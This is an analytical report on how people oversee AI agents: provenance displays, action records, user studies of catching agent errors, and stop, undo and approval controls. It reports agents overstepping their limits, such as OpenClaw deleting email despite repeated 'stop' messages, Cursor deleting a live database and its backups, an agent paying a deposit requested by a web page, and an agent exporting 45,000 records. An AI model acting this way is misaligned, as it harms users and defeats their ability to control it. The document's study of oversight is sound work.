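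A lineage record can show what influenced an agent's action, but not whether that influence was a good reason for it, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. They propose keeping two views of a run, one of everything that happened and one of the evidence for each claim. If information flowed from a source to a claim but nobody has recorded whether the source supports the claim, the evidence view shows only a "candidate" link. A user interface could likewise list "sources the agent read" separately from "sources that support this statement". None of the benchmarks catalogued in the survey tests the whole chain of provenance.

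### Several agents behind one answer

Even a user who checks the sources may not realise how many agents handled them. Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, argue that people judge information partly by who or what they think it came from. A user who sees one assistant when several agents did the work may underestimate how uncertain the result is or how much the agents disagreed. Suppose one researcher agent expects 124 guests at the workshop and another expects 170. If the orchestrator picks the lower number and writes "Expect 124", the user has no reason to suspect that there was another estimate.

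Showing her that several agents were involved could mislead her in the opposite direction. Jang and Sundar expect some people to judge a result credible because several agents agreed on it, or because a specialist handled each step. The agreement may mean little if the agents relied on the same source. Three agents that each have an independent 10 per cent chance of making the same mistake will all make it 0.1 per cent of the time, but if they all copy from one page that has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, they will all be wrong 10 per cent of the time.

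Jang and Sundar propose three kinds of explanation. An action-process explanation shows which agent did what, in what order and why. An uncertainty explanation shows what the system assumed and where its output is least reliable. A coordination explanation shows how the agents divided the work, whether they drew on independent sources, and how the system resolved disagreements. For the workshop, a coordination explanation might read "Two estimates, 124 and 170; the report uses 124", which would give the user a reason to look further.

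Jang and Sundar's paper is a position paper and reports no experiment, so the effect on users of agents is a prediction. There is better evidence that the answer itself can omit disagreement. When Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put debated questions to research products, between 55 and 95 per cent of answers gave only one side. Jang and Sundar also suggest labelling each step with the agent's role, such as "Curator" for an agent that gathers material. The label is meant to prompt users to check the agent's sources, but it may work against their own warning because it could equally make the agent look like a specialist.

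### What prompted an action

An agent that remembers earlier sessions may use information that its user has forgotten sharing. UX Magazine describes a traveller who mentioned three weeks ago that she prefers aisle seats. If the agent now books one without explanation, its choice may seem presumptuous. The article recommends showing the remembered preference and letting her change it. This is a practitioner's advice without data behind it, but Wang and colleagues report a related incident in which ChatGPT began to address people by first names they had never given it, which it had inferred from earlier interactions, even when they had switched off memory.

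A useful display would therefore show whether the user stated the preference or the agent inferred it, and when. A traveller who reads "Aisle seat, because you asked for one on 3 May" knows what to correct. If the display instead reads "Aisle seat, because you chose one on your last two flights", she can also see that the agent may have drawn the wrong conclusion, if those were the only seats left.

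Web pages and documents can prompt actions too, because their text enters the language model's input along with the user's request. Suppose the agent finds a request for a £150 deposit on the caterer's order page and pays it. A record that shows only "Paid £150" leaves the user wondering whether she agreed to it. The record should show "Paid £150 deposit; requested on the caterer's order page, not by you". She may be happy with the payment, but she can now judge it knowing that the request came from the caterer.

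The software can sometimes trace a value to its source by comparing text. If the amount and the account number appear on the caterer's page and nowhere in the user's messages, they came from the page. The comparison fails for values the agent calculated, such as the 124 lunches, and it can't reveal why the model decided to pay. When the origin is unclear, the display can list the outside content the agent had read since the user's last message, and show that the action came after the agent read it without claiming that the content caused the action.

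Some actions have no such origin. When the holiday agent wrote to its user's boss to ask for a raise, neither the user nor any web page had suggested it. The software could accurately have labeled the message "No request found for this message," and the missing request was a good reason to hold it until the user had seen it.

When one agent instructs another, the label needs to name the person or document that started the chain. If the orchestrator reads the caterer's page and tells a payment agent to send the deposit, the label "Requested by the orchestrator" is true but omits the caterer. The user should also be able to see the agents in between if she wants to.

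## Completed actions: what the agent has done and changed

The record of completed actions is whatever a user can consult to find out what the agent has done and what changed as a result. For example, she can't ask who requested a £150 deposit until she knows that the agent paid it. People often miss errors in an agent's work even with a full record in front of them, so this may not be the easiest of the six elements to get right, even though it covers only the past.

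### Four kinds of record

A raw log lists events in the order they happened. In Wang and colleagues' survey of provenance, these events include the user's requests, tool calls and their outputs, reads and writes of the agent's memory, and messages between agents. A narrative summary is a short account in ordinary language, usually written by a model. A difference display, or diff, compares the same thing before and after the run. A list of side effects shows changes the agent made or triggered beyond the result the user asked for.

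Suppose the agent has finished tidying the downloads folder of 400 files.

| Form | What it might show | Question it helps to settle | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log | 700 timed entries, one of them a failed attempt to move an invoice | What did the agent do, and in what order? | Which entries matter |
| Narrative summary | "Sorted your downloads by type and removed 14 duplicates" | What did the work amount to? | Whatever the model left out or got wrong |
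| Difference display | 400 files before and 386 after, with every moved, renamed or missing file | What is different now? | Actions that leave the folder as it was, such as sending a copy elsewhere |
| List of side effects | Installed a program for reading scans; sent 11 scans to a text-recognition website | What else did the agent change or set off? | Effects that the software did not look for |

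A log can be far too long to read. *AgentStepper* (2026), which describes a tool for finding faults in programming agents, cites average run lengths of 23,000 to 1.2 million tokens, depending on the agent. A token is a piece of text, about three-quarters of an English word on average, so the upper figure is roughly 900,000 words. Some of that may be text the model receives again at each step.

Logs also differ in whether the agent writes them. An agent in *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (2026) manages reminders on a person's phone and saves a log of each run. The log covers the data it examined, its decision about each reminder and the reason, any settings it changed and any errors. Users can change what the agent records by editing its instructions. But an action appears in this log only if the agent writes it down, while software that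 records every tool call as it happens doesn't depend on the agent to report it.

Difference displays avoid this dependence because the software can compare the folder with an earlier copy. (The earlier copy also makes it possible to undo the work.) But the comparison shows every change between two moments, including ones the agent didn't make, such as a new file saved by the user's browser during the run. If the software matches files by location, the 60 invoices that the agent moved appear as 60 deletions and 60 additions, and the user may think for a moment that she has lost them. Matching files by content would show 60 moves.

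Even programmers, who have used diffs for decades, find long ones hard to read. *AgentClick* (2026) points out that a text terminal shows a large set of changes as one flat stream of additions and deletions, with too little of the surrounding file to judge whether a change is right. Its interface therefore puts a list of the affected files beside the diff and lets the user open any file in full.

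Listing side effects takes more judgment, because someone has to decide what the user did and didn't ask for. *CoAct-1* (2025) describes an agent that operates computers partly by writing code. A model summarises the programming work under fixed headings, including one for files changed, programs installed and spreadsheet cells edited, and another for which checks passed and what still needs checking. The summary goes to the agent in charge of the job, but the same headings could also help users.

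### Missing errors in a full trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether people can find an agent's errors from its trace. All three used Magentic-UI, whose trace contains the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions and regular screenshots, followed by a final answer.

They began by watching 12 employees of a large technology firm work on the pizza, appetizer and aquarium tasks already described. The later paper says the study informed several projects, so these are probably the same sessions that Mozannar and colleagues used in their own paper. The two accounts shouldn't count as independent evidence.

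Participants working with the agent got the pizza order wrong in one of nine attempts, the appetizers in five of ten and the aquarium savings in ten of twelve, not counting attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults. In total, 16 of the 31 attempts ended in a wrong result, even though the participants were familiar with agents and knew that researchers were watching.

A log entry is good evidence that the agent attempted an action, but weaker evidence that the action worked. In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. A difference display taken from the cart itself would have shown two items regardless of the log.

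The agent's failures on the other tasks were less visible. On the recipe site, it usually didn't scroll down to the examples of appetizers, although it could see the heading above them. In the aquarium task, it often couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. It estimated the price in six attempts, and only three of the participants noticed, but they still didn't get the right answer.

Nine participants found the text, screenshots or plans too wordy, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful steps. Several looked mainly at the final result and read the trace only if something seemed off. This saves time when errors are visible in the result, but an estimated ticket price looks the same as a real one. Participants also didn't always check problems they noticed. One saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

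Some of the errors are debatable. Three participants noticed that the aquarium charged different prices on different days, but they disagreed about whether to use an average, the maximum or weekend prices. One of the three also received only five of six matching recipes and considered that good enough. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues marked such results generously, so strict marking doesn't explain the count of 16.

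### A process that looks reasonable

Since people found the trace too long, the researchers tried three shorter displays on 12 participants, eight of whom had been in the earlier sessions. The Flowchart drew the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The Citation display explained the answer in a paragraph, with phrases the user could click to see a supporting screenshot. The Specification display listed what had to be true for the answer to be right, instead of the agent's process. It put a tick beside each requirement the agent had met, then listed the assumptions the agent had made.

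Participants imagined coming back to a finished run and judged whether its answer was correct. Each saw three tasks per display, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer. They could also reply that there was not enough information, which counted as correct for some tasks. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
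|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

The Flowchart did worst on wrong answers, and participants' explanations suggest why. Six of the 12 accepted a wrong answer at some point because the agent's process made sense to them. "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable," one wrote. A flowchart clearly shows that the agent visited the right website and looked up the right kind of page, but it doesn't show whether the agent copied the wrong number from that page.

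These numbers are weak evidence about which display is best. Each display had its own tasks, so the errors in the Specification's tasks may have been easier to find. The Specification led the Flowchart by only six judgments, and participants took longer with the Specification. They also went back to the full trace eight times with the Specification, four times with the Flowchart, and twice with the Citation display, so the trace may account for some of the Specification's success.

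Participants wanted the full Magentic-UI trace available, even though they disliked reading it. One found that the Specification left its context "very torn apart". When eight of them ranked the displays by how well each would help them check an answer, the trace came first on average, although it came last in overall preference.

### More confidence, and the same number of missed errors

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a display that linked the Specification to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had not found enough information, or a red cross if the agent had found something that contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption scrolled the trace to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four finished tasks with this display and four with a copy of the old one. In each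 set, two of the four answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per task, could use the web freely, and rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Old display | New display | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
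| Confidence when they missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' *g* is an effect size. It expresses the difference between two averages as a multiple of how much individual results vary, so that readers can compare effects measured in seconds with effects measured in rating points. For the time taken to catch an error,

*g* = *J* × (*M*ₙₑᵥᵥ − *M*ₒₗ𝒹) / *s*

where the two *M*s are the average times, *s* is their pooled standard deviation and *J* is a correction that shrinks the result slightly when samples are small. The new display saved 41 seconds, *s* is about 62 seconds and *J* is about 0.97, which gives −0.65. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

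Confidence intervals show how uncertain these effect sizes are by giving the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. With 12 participants, the intervals are very wide. The new display might have saved a great deal of time or added a little, and it might have made judgments moderately worse or much better. Only the interval for participants' confidence excludes zero, and it barely does. The intervals for time and confidence are probably still too narrow, because the calculation treats judgments as independent although several came from the same person.

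From the published averages, we can also calculate that participants missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. This is more discouraging than the accuracy figures suggest, because the entire gain of two correct judgments came from right answers, of which participants rejected two with the old display and none with the new one. In this sample, the new display didn't help participants catch more errors, and those who missed errors felt surer of themselves when using it.

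The green ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers wrote the requirements and ticks by hand, following the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. This fairly imitated how an automatic version might behave, but it meant that some participants saw a prominent mark of success beside the error. The test may also have understated the benefit of the new display in everyday use. Many participants used their web access to redo the task themselves, which few people would do at home, and this could have reduced the difference between the two displays.

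### Choosing between detail and summary

An execution error usually occurs in a single step, so a record of the agent's actions must include that step to expose the error. But a record of every step is too long for most people to read. A summary is short enough, but it outlines the process and omits the details of how the agent carried it out.

Having the agent choose which details to keep doesn't fully solve this. When a model reduces 700 log entries to seven sentences, it includes an error only if it identifies the error as worth mentioning. An agent that detects that it has misread a price will often correct the price. The errors left at the end of a run are therefore largely ones the agent didn't detect, and these are unlikely to appear in its summary.

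*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports examples of such errors from researchers who use agents. One discovered by accident that the agent had run an experiment with a sample of 20 instead of 2,000. Another noticed that one faulty condition in the code had invalidated a whole experiment, but only because they knew the field well enough to find the result suspicious. The summary "Ran the experiment and analysed the results" would have been accurate for both runs without revealing either error.

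A short record can include some details that help users spot errors nobody has identified yet. Software can count quantities directly and report them, such as "Sample size: 20", "Pages opened: 3" or "Items in cart: 2". A researcher who expected a sample of 2,000 would notice the problem. Listing assumptions helps in a similar way, and participants who tried the Specification praised that part of it. A short entry such as "Used an estimated youth price" shows the user where to look. But the software has to detect that the agent made an assumption, which is much harder than counting items.

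The arrangement of a record matters as well as its length. *AgentGUI* (2026) describes an interface that shows the same run at several levels of detail, from an overview of the time spent on each task to a complete console log. AgentStepper shows summaries and full messages together, with changes to the code in a separate history. In *Graph of Trace* (2026), experts gave reading an agent's raw dialogue, logs and code an average score of 2.51 for usability, and gave a diagram of the same kind of work 4.43 for interpretability. Because the two ratings measure different qualities, the gap is only suggestive, and a high rating doesn't show that the diagram helps people find errors.

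### Paths the agent did not take

A record of an agent's actions leaves out the ones it considered and rejected. Suh and colleagues designed Atlas to show them. It draws a finished run as a tree with the user's goal at the root. Branches show which directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out, and clicking a branch brings up the recorded reason.

Fourteen researchers compared Atlas with an ordinary chat window and document viewer, reviewing one finished run in each. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items, mostly papers. Both interfaces contained the directions that the agent had put off or ruled out, but participants had trouble finding them in the chat. On a seven-point scale, they gave Atlas a median of 6.0 for making the agent's decisions clear, and the chat 3.8. Six of them then used Atlas for about a week. One had gathered from the chat summary that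 an experiment had run successfully, but learned from the tree in Atlas that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

Suh and colleagues measured what people felt they understood but did not test whether they were right. The Magentic-UI experiment showed that confidence can rise without accuracy. Some of the branches may also show options the agent never weighed, listed only because its instructions called for them. When choosing a direction, the agent was told to list two or three options it was putting off, unless only one path was plausible.

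*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing users alternatives, including those the agent did not consider. In its example, a teacher asks an agent for the cost of taking 50 children and six adults to an aquarium. She checks the agent's work against the website, finds it correct and approves the purchase. On arrival she owes a surcharge, because the agent assumed that all the children lived in the state. A full log of the run would contain no error. She needed a display of the point where the price depended on residency, with the total for each answer.

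An Agentic Path Map shows the path the agent took beside other defensible paths, including where they diverge and how their results differ. To work out what such maps could look like, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues reviewed 56 papers on tools that present several options and identified eight design choices, such as how many paths to show and whether the user or the agent generates them.

Their experiment varied how many analysis paths participants saw. The 48 participants knew some statistics but were not experts. Each considered whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and whether the size of a group of capuchin monkeys affects its chance of winning a fight. Analysts can reasonably approach either question in several ways, for example by allowing for different background factors, and for these datasets the answers ranged from positive to negative. For one question,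 participants saw a single analysis, which the researchers had chosen from the extremes of the range. For the other, they saw either three or nine analyses side by side. Participants stated their beliefs before and after seeing the analyses.

The main measure was the weight that people gave to an extreme result:

weight of advice = (final belief − initial belief) / (displayed result − initial belief)

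The weight measures how far people move from their initial belief toward a result they see. A weight of 0 means ignoring the result, and 1 means adopting it completely, so someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 6 has a weight of 0.6. Seeing several paths lowered the weight by about 0.28 on average (interval 0.15 to 0.41), and participants' final beliefs were closer to the middle of the range. They also spent about 138 seconds longer reviewing and reported more mental effort. Showing nine paths instead of three seemed to add little, but the comparison was too imprecise to be sure.

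When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 people named a specific alternative, such as another background factor to allow for. This is a good reason not to rely on users to spot a questionable assumption in a log.

The experiment supports showing alternatives, but it did not test an agent that finds them. Human experts had written all the paths for a set of test problems, and participants learned this only at the end. A model might produce far-fetched alternatives or miss the one that matters. The single analysis was also deliberately extreme, so the benefit would probably be smaller for an agent whose answer was already typical. Each alternative also takes the agent extra work. It can easily look up several ticket prices, but it can't buy the tickets three ways to compare the results.

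### What leaves no entry in the log

When an agent searches for a youth price and doesn't find one, it can leave an entry for the failed search, but it leaves nothing if it never opens the page with the price. The user may need to know which happened, because a failed search may mean the price doesn't exist, while a page the agent skipped is one she could check herself in a minute. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies repeatedly asked for a way to tell the difference. One said "I can't really check that" about the agent's claim to have searched thoroughly.

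*EnvOS* (2026) examined 82 attempts by an agent to book a slot on a website for clinic appointments. None of the run records contained enough evidence to tell that the slot the agent chose had been free. The site's list of appointments didn't show dates, so the agent had to open each of the four existing appointments to learn which slots were taken, and in 78 attempts it opened only one. The records didn't show that any booking was wrong, either.

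The remedy is to build part of the record from the task instead of the log. For the clinic, the interface could list all four existing appointments and mark one "opened" and three "not opened". For the recipe site, it could show "Read the top of the page; did not scroll further". This works when the software can determine what there was to look at. It's much harder for an open-ended search, where nobody has a complete list of places the agent should have tried.

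The agent's log may also miss effects outside the application. Suppose the agent runs a small program to rename files, and the program also changes a settings file and contacts a website. The log may contain only the command that started the program. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) describes the difference between what an agent's software reports and what the operating system detects. The operating system can detect the changed file and the network connection, but it can't determine which of the agent's actions caused them, or whether an unrelated program did.

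ExecWeave collects both kinds of record and tries to connect them. It links a command to a process (a running program) only when exactly one observed process fits, and labels the link as an inference. In tests, it correctly made no link when several processes fitted. But when the true process was missing from the observations, it could link the command to the wrong one because no other candidate was left. Its portable version checks the system at intervals and can miss a process that starts and ends between two checks. This monitoring also slows the computer. Across three test workloads, the median increase in running time ranged from 62 to 409 per cent, so a ten-minute job would take between 16 and 51 minutes. Wong and Chen did not measure whether the combined record helps people find faults.

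Monitoring only the points where an action leaves the system takes fewer resources. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes software that intercepts an agent's outgoing email, checks it against the organisation's rules, then allows or blocks it and makes a signed, timestamped record either way. This record doesn't depend on the agent's own account of what it did, and a user can read a list of six outgoing emails far more easily than a full log.

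Even this covers only what the software controls. If an agent moves a meeting in a shared calendar, the calendar service may email all 12 people invited. The agent's log and the list of outgoing messages would omit those emails and still be accurate, because the agent itself only moved the meeting. To include them, the software would need built-in information about how that calendar behaves, or would have to query the service afterwards for what it had sent.

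## Controls: how the user can intervene

A record can show a user that her agent moved a meeting she wanted to keep, but she needs a control to do anything about it. A control helps only if she knows it exists, she can reach it in time, and it works. Some participants who used Manus missed the message inviting them to send new instructions during a run. Wang and colleagues describe a German man whose Alexa speaker began playing music at full volume at two in the morning while he was out. He couldn't stop it from his phone, and the music played until the police entered his flat and unplugged the speaker.

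In the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, users who regained control generally did so from outside the interface they had used to instruct the agent.

### What each control does to a run

Suppose an agent has sorted 212 of the 400 files in a downloads folder when its user decides to intervene.

| Control | Effect on the run | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The software holds one action until the user answers | If she declines, the files stay as they are and the agent may try another way |
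| Pause | No new action starts, but the run can continue later | 212 sorted files and 188 unsorted ones, once any action already under way has ended |
| Redirect | The agent receives a new instruction and carries on | Earlier work that followed the old instruction |
| Take over | The user does the work herself while the agent waits | A mixture of her changes and the agent's, which the agent's plan may not reflect |
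| Stop | The run ends | Half-finished work, and perhaps requests that another service is still processing |
| Undo | The software reverses actions the agent has completed | The earlier arrangement, as far as the software kept what it needs to restore it |

Users may expect one control to have the effect of another. Stopping the agent doesn't put back any of the 212 files it has already sorted. If the user undoes a deletion while the agent is still looking for duplicates, it may delete the same file again, because undoing doesn't end the run. If she redirects the agent by typing "Sort by year instead", she may end up with 212 files sorted by kind and 188 by year, unless the agent also re-sorts the first 212. When she hands the folder back after taking over, it no longer matches the agent's last listing, so the agent should list it again before moving anything.

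### Four messages in three minutes

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her Gmail inbox after the same setup had worked well on a small test inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshot of the conversation.

Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens a conversation that has grown too long for the model's input. Yue said that her original instruction was lost as a result. The agent then began running commands that removed her email. One had the comment "Nuclear option" and was meant to trash everything older than 15 February except messages on a list to keep.

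At 6:00 pm, Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one with a comment about looping until everything old was gone. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and ended the process.

Wang and colleagues report that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails. Some of the emails may have been recoverable, because the command in the screenshot refers to the trash, and mail services usually let people recover messages from there for a time.

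Yue knew she could message the agent, and she had her phone in her hand, but her messages didn't work, so they failed the third condition. Ending the process did work, but she had to do that from somewhere else.

### A stop request and a stop command

A chat message telling an agent to stop and a stop button act on different parts of the system. The message becomes text in the model's input, so it works only if the model receives it, prioritizes it over the rest of the input, and doesn't make another tool call. The stop button sends a command to the surrounding software, which can end the current action and block further ones regardless of what text the model produces.

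The message may also arrive late. OpenClaw's documentation describes several ways of handling a message sent during a run. In "steer" mode, the model receives it after the current tool calls have finished and before its next decision. In "followup" and "collect" modes, the message is held until the run is over. Only "interrupt" mode aborts the run. Openskynet, a project derived from OpenClaw, contains an older description of these modes that gives "collect" as the default. If Yue's agent used that setting, her requests to stop the deletion would have been held until the deletion ended. Her settings aren't public, so this is only a possible explanation.

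Steering might not have been enough either. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, ordinary steering doesn't interrupt a tool call already running. If a single command loops through an inbox until it has removed every old email, the model can't receive "Stop" until the loop finishes.

OpenClaw (2026) soon expanded the list of messages that the software itself treats as commands to halt a run. Version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after Yue's post, added "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that". These match two of her messages, although the release notes don't mention her. The notes describe the change as an expansion, which implies that some phrases had worked before, but Yue would have needed to know which ones.

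Matching phrases is still a fragile way to build a stop control. "Stop don't do anything" isn't among the examples in the notes, though its meaning is plain. Looser matching would catch it but could also halt a run when a user writes "Please stop the newsletter from reaching my inbox". A separate button avoids this problem. Replit's *Message Queue* describes a coding agent that lets a user leave a message for later, press "Steer now" to add it to the current work, or press "Stop" to interrupt the work. The user can therefore see which option she has chosen.

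Ending a process abruptly may leave a half-written file, and it can't undo actions the agent has already started. Wang and colleagues describe an Australian telecommunications company whose incident-management bot kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to stop it, and stopping the bot didn't bring back the technicians already on the road.

### Nine seconds

Cursor, a coding agent working for a firm called PocketOS, deleted the company's live database and backups in roughly nine seconds. It had a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. It had a digital key that someone had issued for managing internet domains, but the key could also be used to delete the live database.

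A user can prevent damage during a run only if

*n* + *d* + *r* + *e* < *T*

where *n* is the time she takes to notice the action, *d* the time to decide that it is wrong, *r* the time to reach the control, *e* the time the control takes to have an effect, and *T* the time before the damage is done. For Yue, *r* included a run to another computer. For PocketOS, *T* was about nine seconds. Suppose a developer had been staring at the screen and took two seconds to notice the command, four to realise that it concerned the live database, one to press stop, and the software took two more to act. That adds up to nine, so she would have been too late, and few people stare at the screen during a routine test.

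A faster stop button would shorten *e* and *r*, but it would do little to shorten the time people need to read and understand. For actions this fast, the user needs to be able to intervene before the action starts. A prompt asking her to approve the action removes the time limit because the agent won't act until she answers.

Even with an approval step, the user still has to recognise the danger. Wang and colleagues report that someone induced a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records by phrasing the request as routine administration. The agent didn't need approval, and the system logged the export only after the data had left. A prompt showing the number of records and their destination would have helped. If the prompt had only repeated the wording of the request, a busy employee might well have approved it.

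### What undo depends on

Google's Antigravity, another coding agent, was clearing one project's cache of replaceable temporary files when it ran a command that deleted the user's entire drive partition. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed.

An undo button in Antigravity's interface could not have restored what the agent deleted, because no other copy existed. Software can reverse a move if it knows the old location, and a deletion if a copy of the file still exists. Neither agent had arranged a backup, but the photographs that Claude Cowork deleted, which also bypassed the trash, were still in Apple's online storage, a service outside the agent.

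Some actions can't be undone because they have changed someone else's position. In another of the incidents, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list. When its user asked it to reverse this, the agent reported that it couldn't restore the member's place. A refund or an apology can make up for some of these actions, but the interface shouldn't label either one "Undo".

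Yocco recommends showing how long the user can undo an action, for example "Undo available for 15 minutes". This is useful for a hotel booking with a cancellation period. It helps less when the user is away for an hour, or when the harm is that someone has already read a private document.

### Why people approve almost everything

An approval prompt can meet all three conditions and still fail, because the user may approve an action without considering it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for people paying less attention to prompts when they face many of them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked before every command or file change, and users accepted 93 per cent of the prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent.

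A high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue. If only 2 of 1,000 commands are dangerous, a perfectly careful user will approve 998. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the prompts were probably for safe commands. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposed, so they don't approve everything by reflex. But a plan gives people more to disagree with than a command to list files, and they may reject it for many reasons, including taste.

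Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and at some point the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it had no effect.) The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check, a separate model that reviews actions in place of the user. The published totals imply these results:

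| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, and the check caught 89 per cent. Requiring both to approve a command before it ran would have caught 943 of them, or 89.6 per cent, so human review added very little to the check.

Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't fully explain the approvals, since testers allowed about 83 per cent of dangerous commands even early on. Some may not have understood the commands, and none had their own files at risk. A developer protecting her company's database might block many more. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product, which now uses the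 automated check by default for many customers.

Its data from real use also favour the automated check but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own settings, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

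Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users had already, at some time, turned off Claude Code's permission checks or told it not to ask again about certain kinds of command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. If a product asks too often, users may therefore turn off its prompts and miss the important ones.

### Competence or complacency

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 per cent of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9 per cent among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

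Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. The reasons for interrupting give this some support. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent). Another 17 per cent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Claude assigned these reasons, and Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the underlying conversations to check them.

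These figures are also consistent with growing complacency. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasizes how little interventions increase as users grant more freedom. Even experienced users let about 91 per cent of turns run uninterrupted. Some of the rise in interruptions would occur even if users were no more vigilant, because a user who approves each action can object by declining, while one who has switched approvals off has to interrupt. Turns may also last longer without approvals, which leaves more time to interrupt each one.

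A low interruption rate may mean that the agent needs little correction or that nobody is watching, and the data don't show which. To find out, researchers would have to measure what share of harmful actions people stopped in time, at each level of experience. The people who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the product enough to stay, so they may have differed from other beginners at the start. The study does show that experienced users supervise less by approving actions and more by interrupting them. They therefore depend more on a working stop control, which can't protect them from a deletion that takes nine seconds.

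Agents can also hand control back to the user unprompted. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Such stops help when the model detects its own uncertainty, but not when an agent confidently mistakes a whole drive for a project's cache.

### Fewer prompts, and what they cost

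Users have the most opportunities to intervene when they approve every step, but Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that they then can't start a large task and walk away. The alternatives all remove some of those opportunities so that the agent can work with fewer interruptions.

Asking only about consequential actions would remove most prompts. In the February study, only 0.8 per cent of tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, a run of 500 calls would produce four prompts, few enough that a user might read them. But the software has to identify the right four. A rule that treated clearing a cache as harmless would have let Antigravity's command through, so the rule has to check what the command would delete. Some reversible actions need a prompt too. When a journalist asked Operator to find cheap eggs, it bought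 a dozen for about $31. He could perhaps have returned them, but he would surely have wanted to be asked first. And if the user is away when a prompt appears, the run waits until she returns.

An automated check avoids the wait by deciding for the user. In Anthropic's March tests, it needlessly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions, or about 40. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions by agents that went further than their users wanted. In these cases it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's instructions as consent, for example by taking "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says the check is arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully, and still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

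The check may also make a run harder to follow, because a user who is seldom asked for permission has fewer chances to learn what the agent is doing. When the check blocks an action, Claude Code usually either finds a safer route by itself or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it goes back to manual approvals. Anthropic measured how many dangerous actions got through but did not test what users knew about their runs.

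Restore points let the user undo an agent's changes by returning to a copy of the files that the software saved before the run or before each risky step. She doesn't have to watch the agent while it works. However, saving copies takes storage and time, and returning to a copy from noon also removes whatever she wrote herself at one o'clock, unless the software can separate her changes from the agent's. Restoring files also can't unsend an email. The copy has to be stored somewhere the agent can't delete it. PocketOS had backups, but its agent deleted them along with the database.

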